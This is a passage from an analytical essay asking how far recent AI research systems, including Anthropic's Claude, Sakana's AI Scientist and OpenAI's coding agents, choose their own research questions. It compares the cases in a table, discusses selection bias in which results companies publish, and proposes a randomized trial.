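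The finding soon became controversial. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. This weakens the claim that the discovery was new, but it supports the claim that the agents chose well, because specialists had independently thought the enzymes worth studying. That support would be much weaker if the agents had come across traces of the team's work in their training data or searches.

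In another Anthropic project, *Claude accelerates protein design*, people picked 15 target proteins, and Claude designed new proteins to bind to them with very little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, though the rate for single targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Most of the targets were standard ones, because the team wanted to compare its results with published success rates. If Claude had chosen its own targets, it would have been much harder to tell whether it had done well.

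### A system that proposes its own papers

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built its AI Scientist to do research without people supplying the question. In the first version, which Lu and colleagues described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), people provided working code for a small area of machine learning. The system brainstormed changes to the code, scored each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility, searched for earlier work, ran the experiments and wrote a paper.

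*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) found that the system often mistook established ideas for new ones, including micro-batching, a standard way to split up training data. The system wasn't strong technically either, as five of the 12 experiments it attempted failed because of coding errors.

The second version, described by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) in *The AI Scientist-v2*, didn't need the starting code. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew some submissions might come from an AI system. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

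The successful paper tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a network combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that it didn't. The negative result suited the workshop, which was about disappointing results in deep learning. Sakana's staff had given the system the workshop's theme, and they read the papers it produced and submitted the three they liked best. They judged that none of the three would have met the standard of the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of submissions than workshops do.

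So the system chose its question in the sense that no person had suggested that penalty. This is evidence that an AI system in 2025 could pose a question that three reviewers found acceptable, although people narrowed the field beforehand and selected from its output afterwards. The system also reported a null result, which is rare for an AI and which the models in Bao and colleagues' survey hardly ever predicted. The workshop had asked for null results, which fits the suggestion that their shortage is partly due to the instructions AI systems receive.

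### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

These examples are all showpieces, and what researchers delegate on an ordinary day may be a better guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the output of coding agents used by the company's own staff by stage of research: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Output rose in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

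That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the fragments of text that models produce, and a decision takes few of them. If an agent recommends one experiment over another in 100 tokens and then writes 100,000 tokens of code to run it, planning makes up 0.1% of the output but determines the rest. The same would be true of a human researcher whose every keystroke was recorded. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

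A second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, focuses on the agents' uneven abilities. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the two extremes, a 79% success rate on tasks involving monitoring training runs and a 75% failure rate on those involving writing the code that serves models to users. Someone assigned both kinds of task, and a person who hands over the monitoring of a run has already decided that the run is worth the computing time.

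The success rates in the September report also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This is sensible for measuring reliability, but it excludes most of the open-ended work where research taste would show. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been choices about direction and others fixes to code, and it would be useful to know the proportions.

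In September OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A system could meet that definition without ever choosing a question. The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would presumably require the system to do more of the choosing, though the company still intends humans to supervise it.

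### How much the cases can show

The table shows who did what. "Goal" means the broad aim or the decision to take up a problem, and "question" means the precise version of that aim or problem.

| Case | Goal | Question | Method | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI's staff | Erdős | The model | Mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture | Mathew and Alpöge | Earlier mathematicians | Alpöge and Claude | Mathematicians and proof checkers |
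| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | Mathematicians and proof checkers |
| Smooth 4D Poincaré conjecture | OpenAI | Earlier mathematicians | The model, partly following Morrison's programme | Proof checker, with mathematicians now reading the papers |
| Co-Scientist on gene transfer | Penadés's team | Penadés's team | The system proposed an answer, which the team had already tested | Penadés's team |
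| Robin | FutureHouse's scientists | Robin | Robin, within a fixed workflow | Robin and the scientists |
| Kosmos | Scientists with a dataset | Mostly Kosmos | Kosmos | Scientists |
| Anthropic's enzymes | Anthropic's scientists | Largely Claude, by Anthropic's account | Claude for the search, people in the laboratory | Anthropic, with outside biologists disputing the novelty |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Sakana's staff and the workshop | The system | The system | Sakana's staff, then reviewers |
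| Daily work at OpenAI | Researchers | Mostly researchers | Researchers and agents | Researchers |

People set the goal every time. The second column is more mixed, and the systems that framed their own questions have much less impressive results than the ones that didn't. Who framed the question may not explain this gap, because the two groups also differ in other ways. The mathematical results come from the strongest models of 2026, while those of Robin, Kosmos and the AI Scientist come from models a year or more older. Biology is also slower than mathematics and has no proof checker. The enzyme finding is the only recent case of a system framing its own question, and it will take years to learn how much it matters.

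Companies also decide which cases the public hears about. When OpenAI published a set of examples of GPT-5 helping scientists, it warned that they were "not a systematic sample". Suppose a system choosing its own questions picks an excellent one 2% of the time. A company that let it try 100 times would have an 87% chance of at least one excellent choice to announce, and readers would never see the rest. One success can show that a system is able to choose an excellent question, but readers need to know the number of attempts to judge how often it does.

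There are few stories of AI systems choosing brilliant questions, even though this bias should favor them, since a company would love to publish one. I think that is some evidence that the systems are bad at it. But answers to well-known questions are easier to publicize. Everyone can see that proving the Riemann hypothesis is an achievement. If a model had posed and answered an important question of its own, the company would first have to persuade people that the question was important, which might take ten years.

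People may also choose the questions themselves for reasons unrelated to AI systems' ability. A laboratory head has to justify spending to a funder, a company has limited computing time, and most researchers became researchers because they wanted to work on their own questions. OpenAI ended its announcement of the unit distance result by saying that "People choose the problems that matter". This describes how the company works, or perhaps how it thinks things should be, rather than a failed attempt by the model to choose a problem. Agents given some freedom, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, have often used it badly, but people had given them their questions too.

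OpenAI could test this more easily than most organizations because its researchers run a great many experiments, and many produce results within days. For a few months, the company could randomly assign half of a small share of its computing time to experiments chosen by researchers and half to experiments chosen by agents, with the same agents carrying out all of them. Staff who didn't know who had chosen each experiment could then decide which results to build on. The trial would at least count the failures, but it would only test choices of single experiments, in one fast-moving field, under a goal that people had set.
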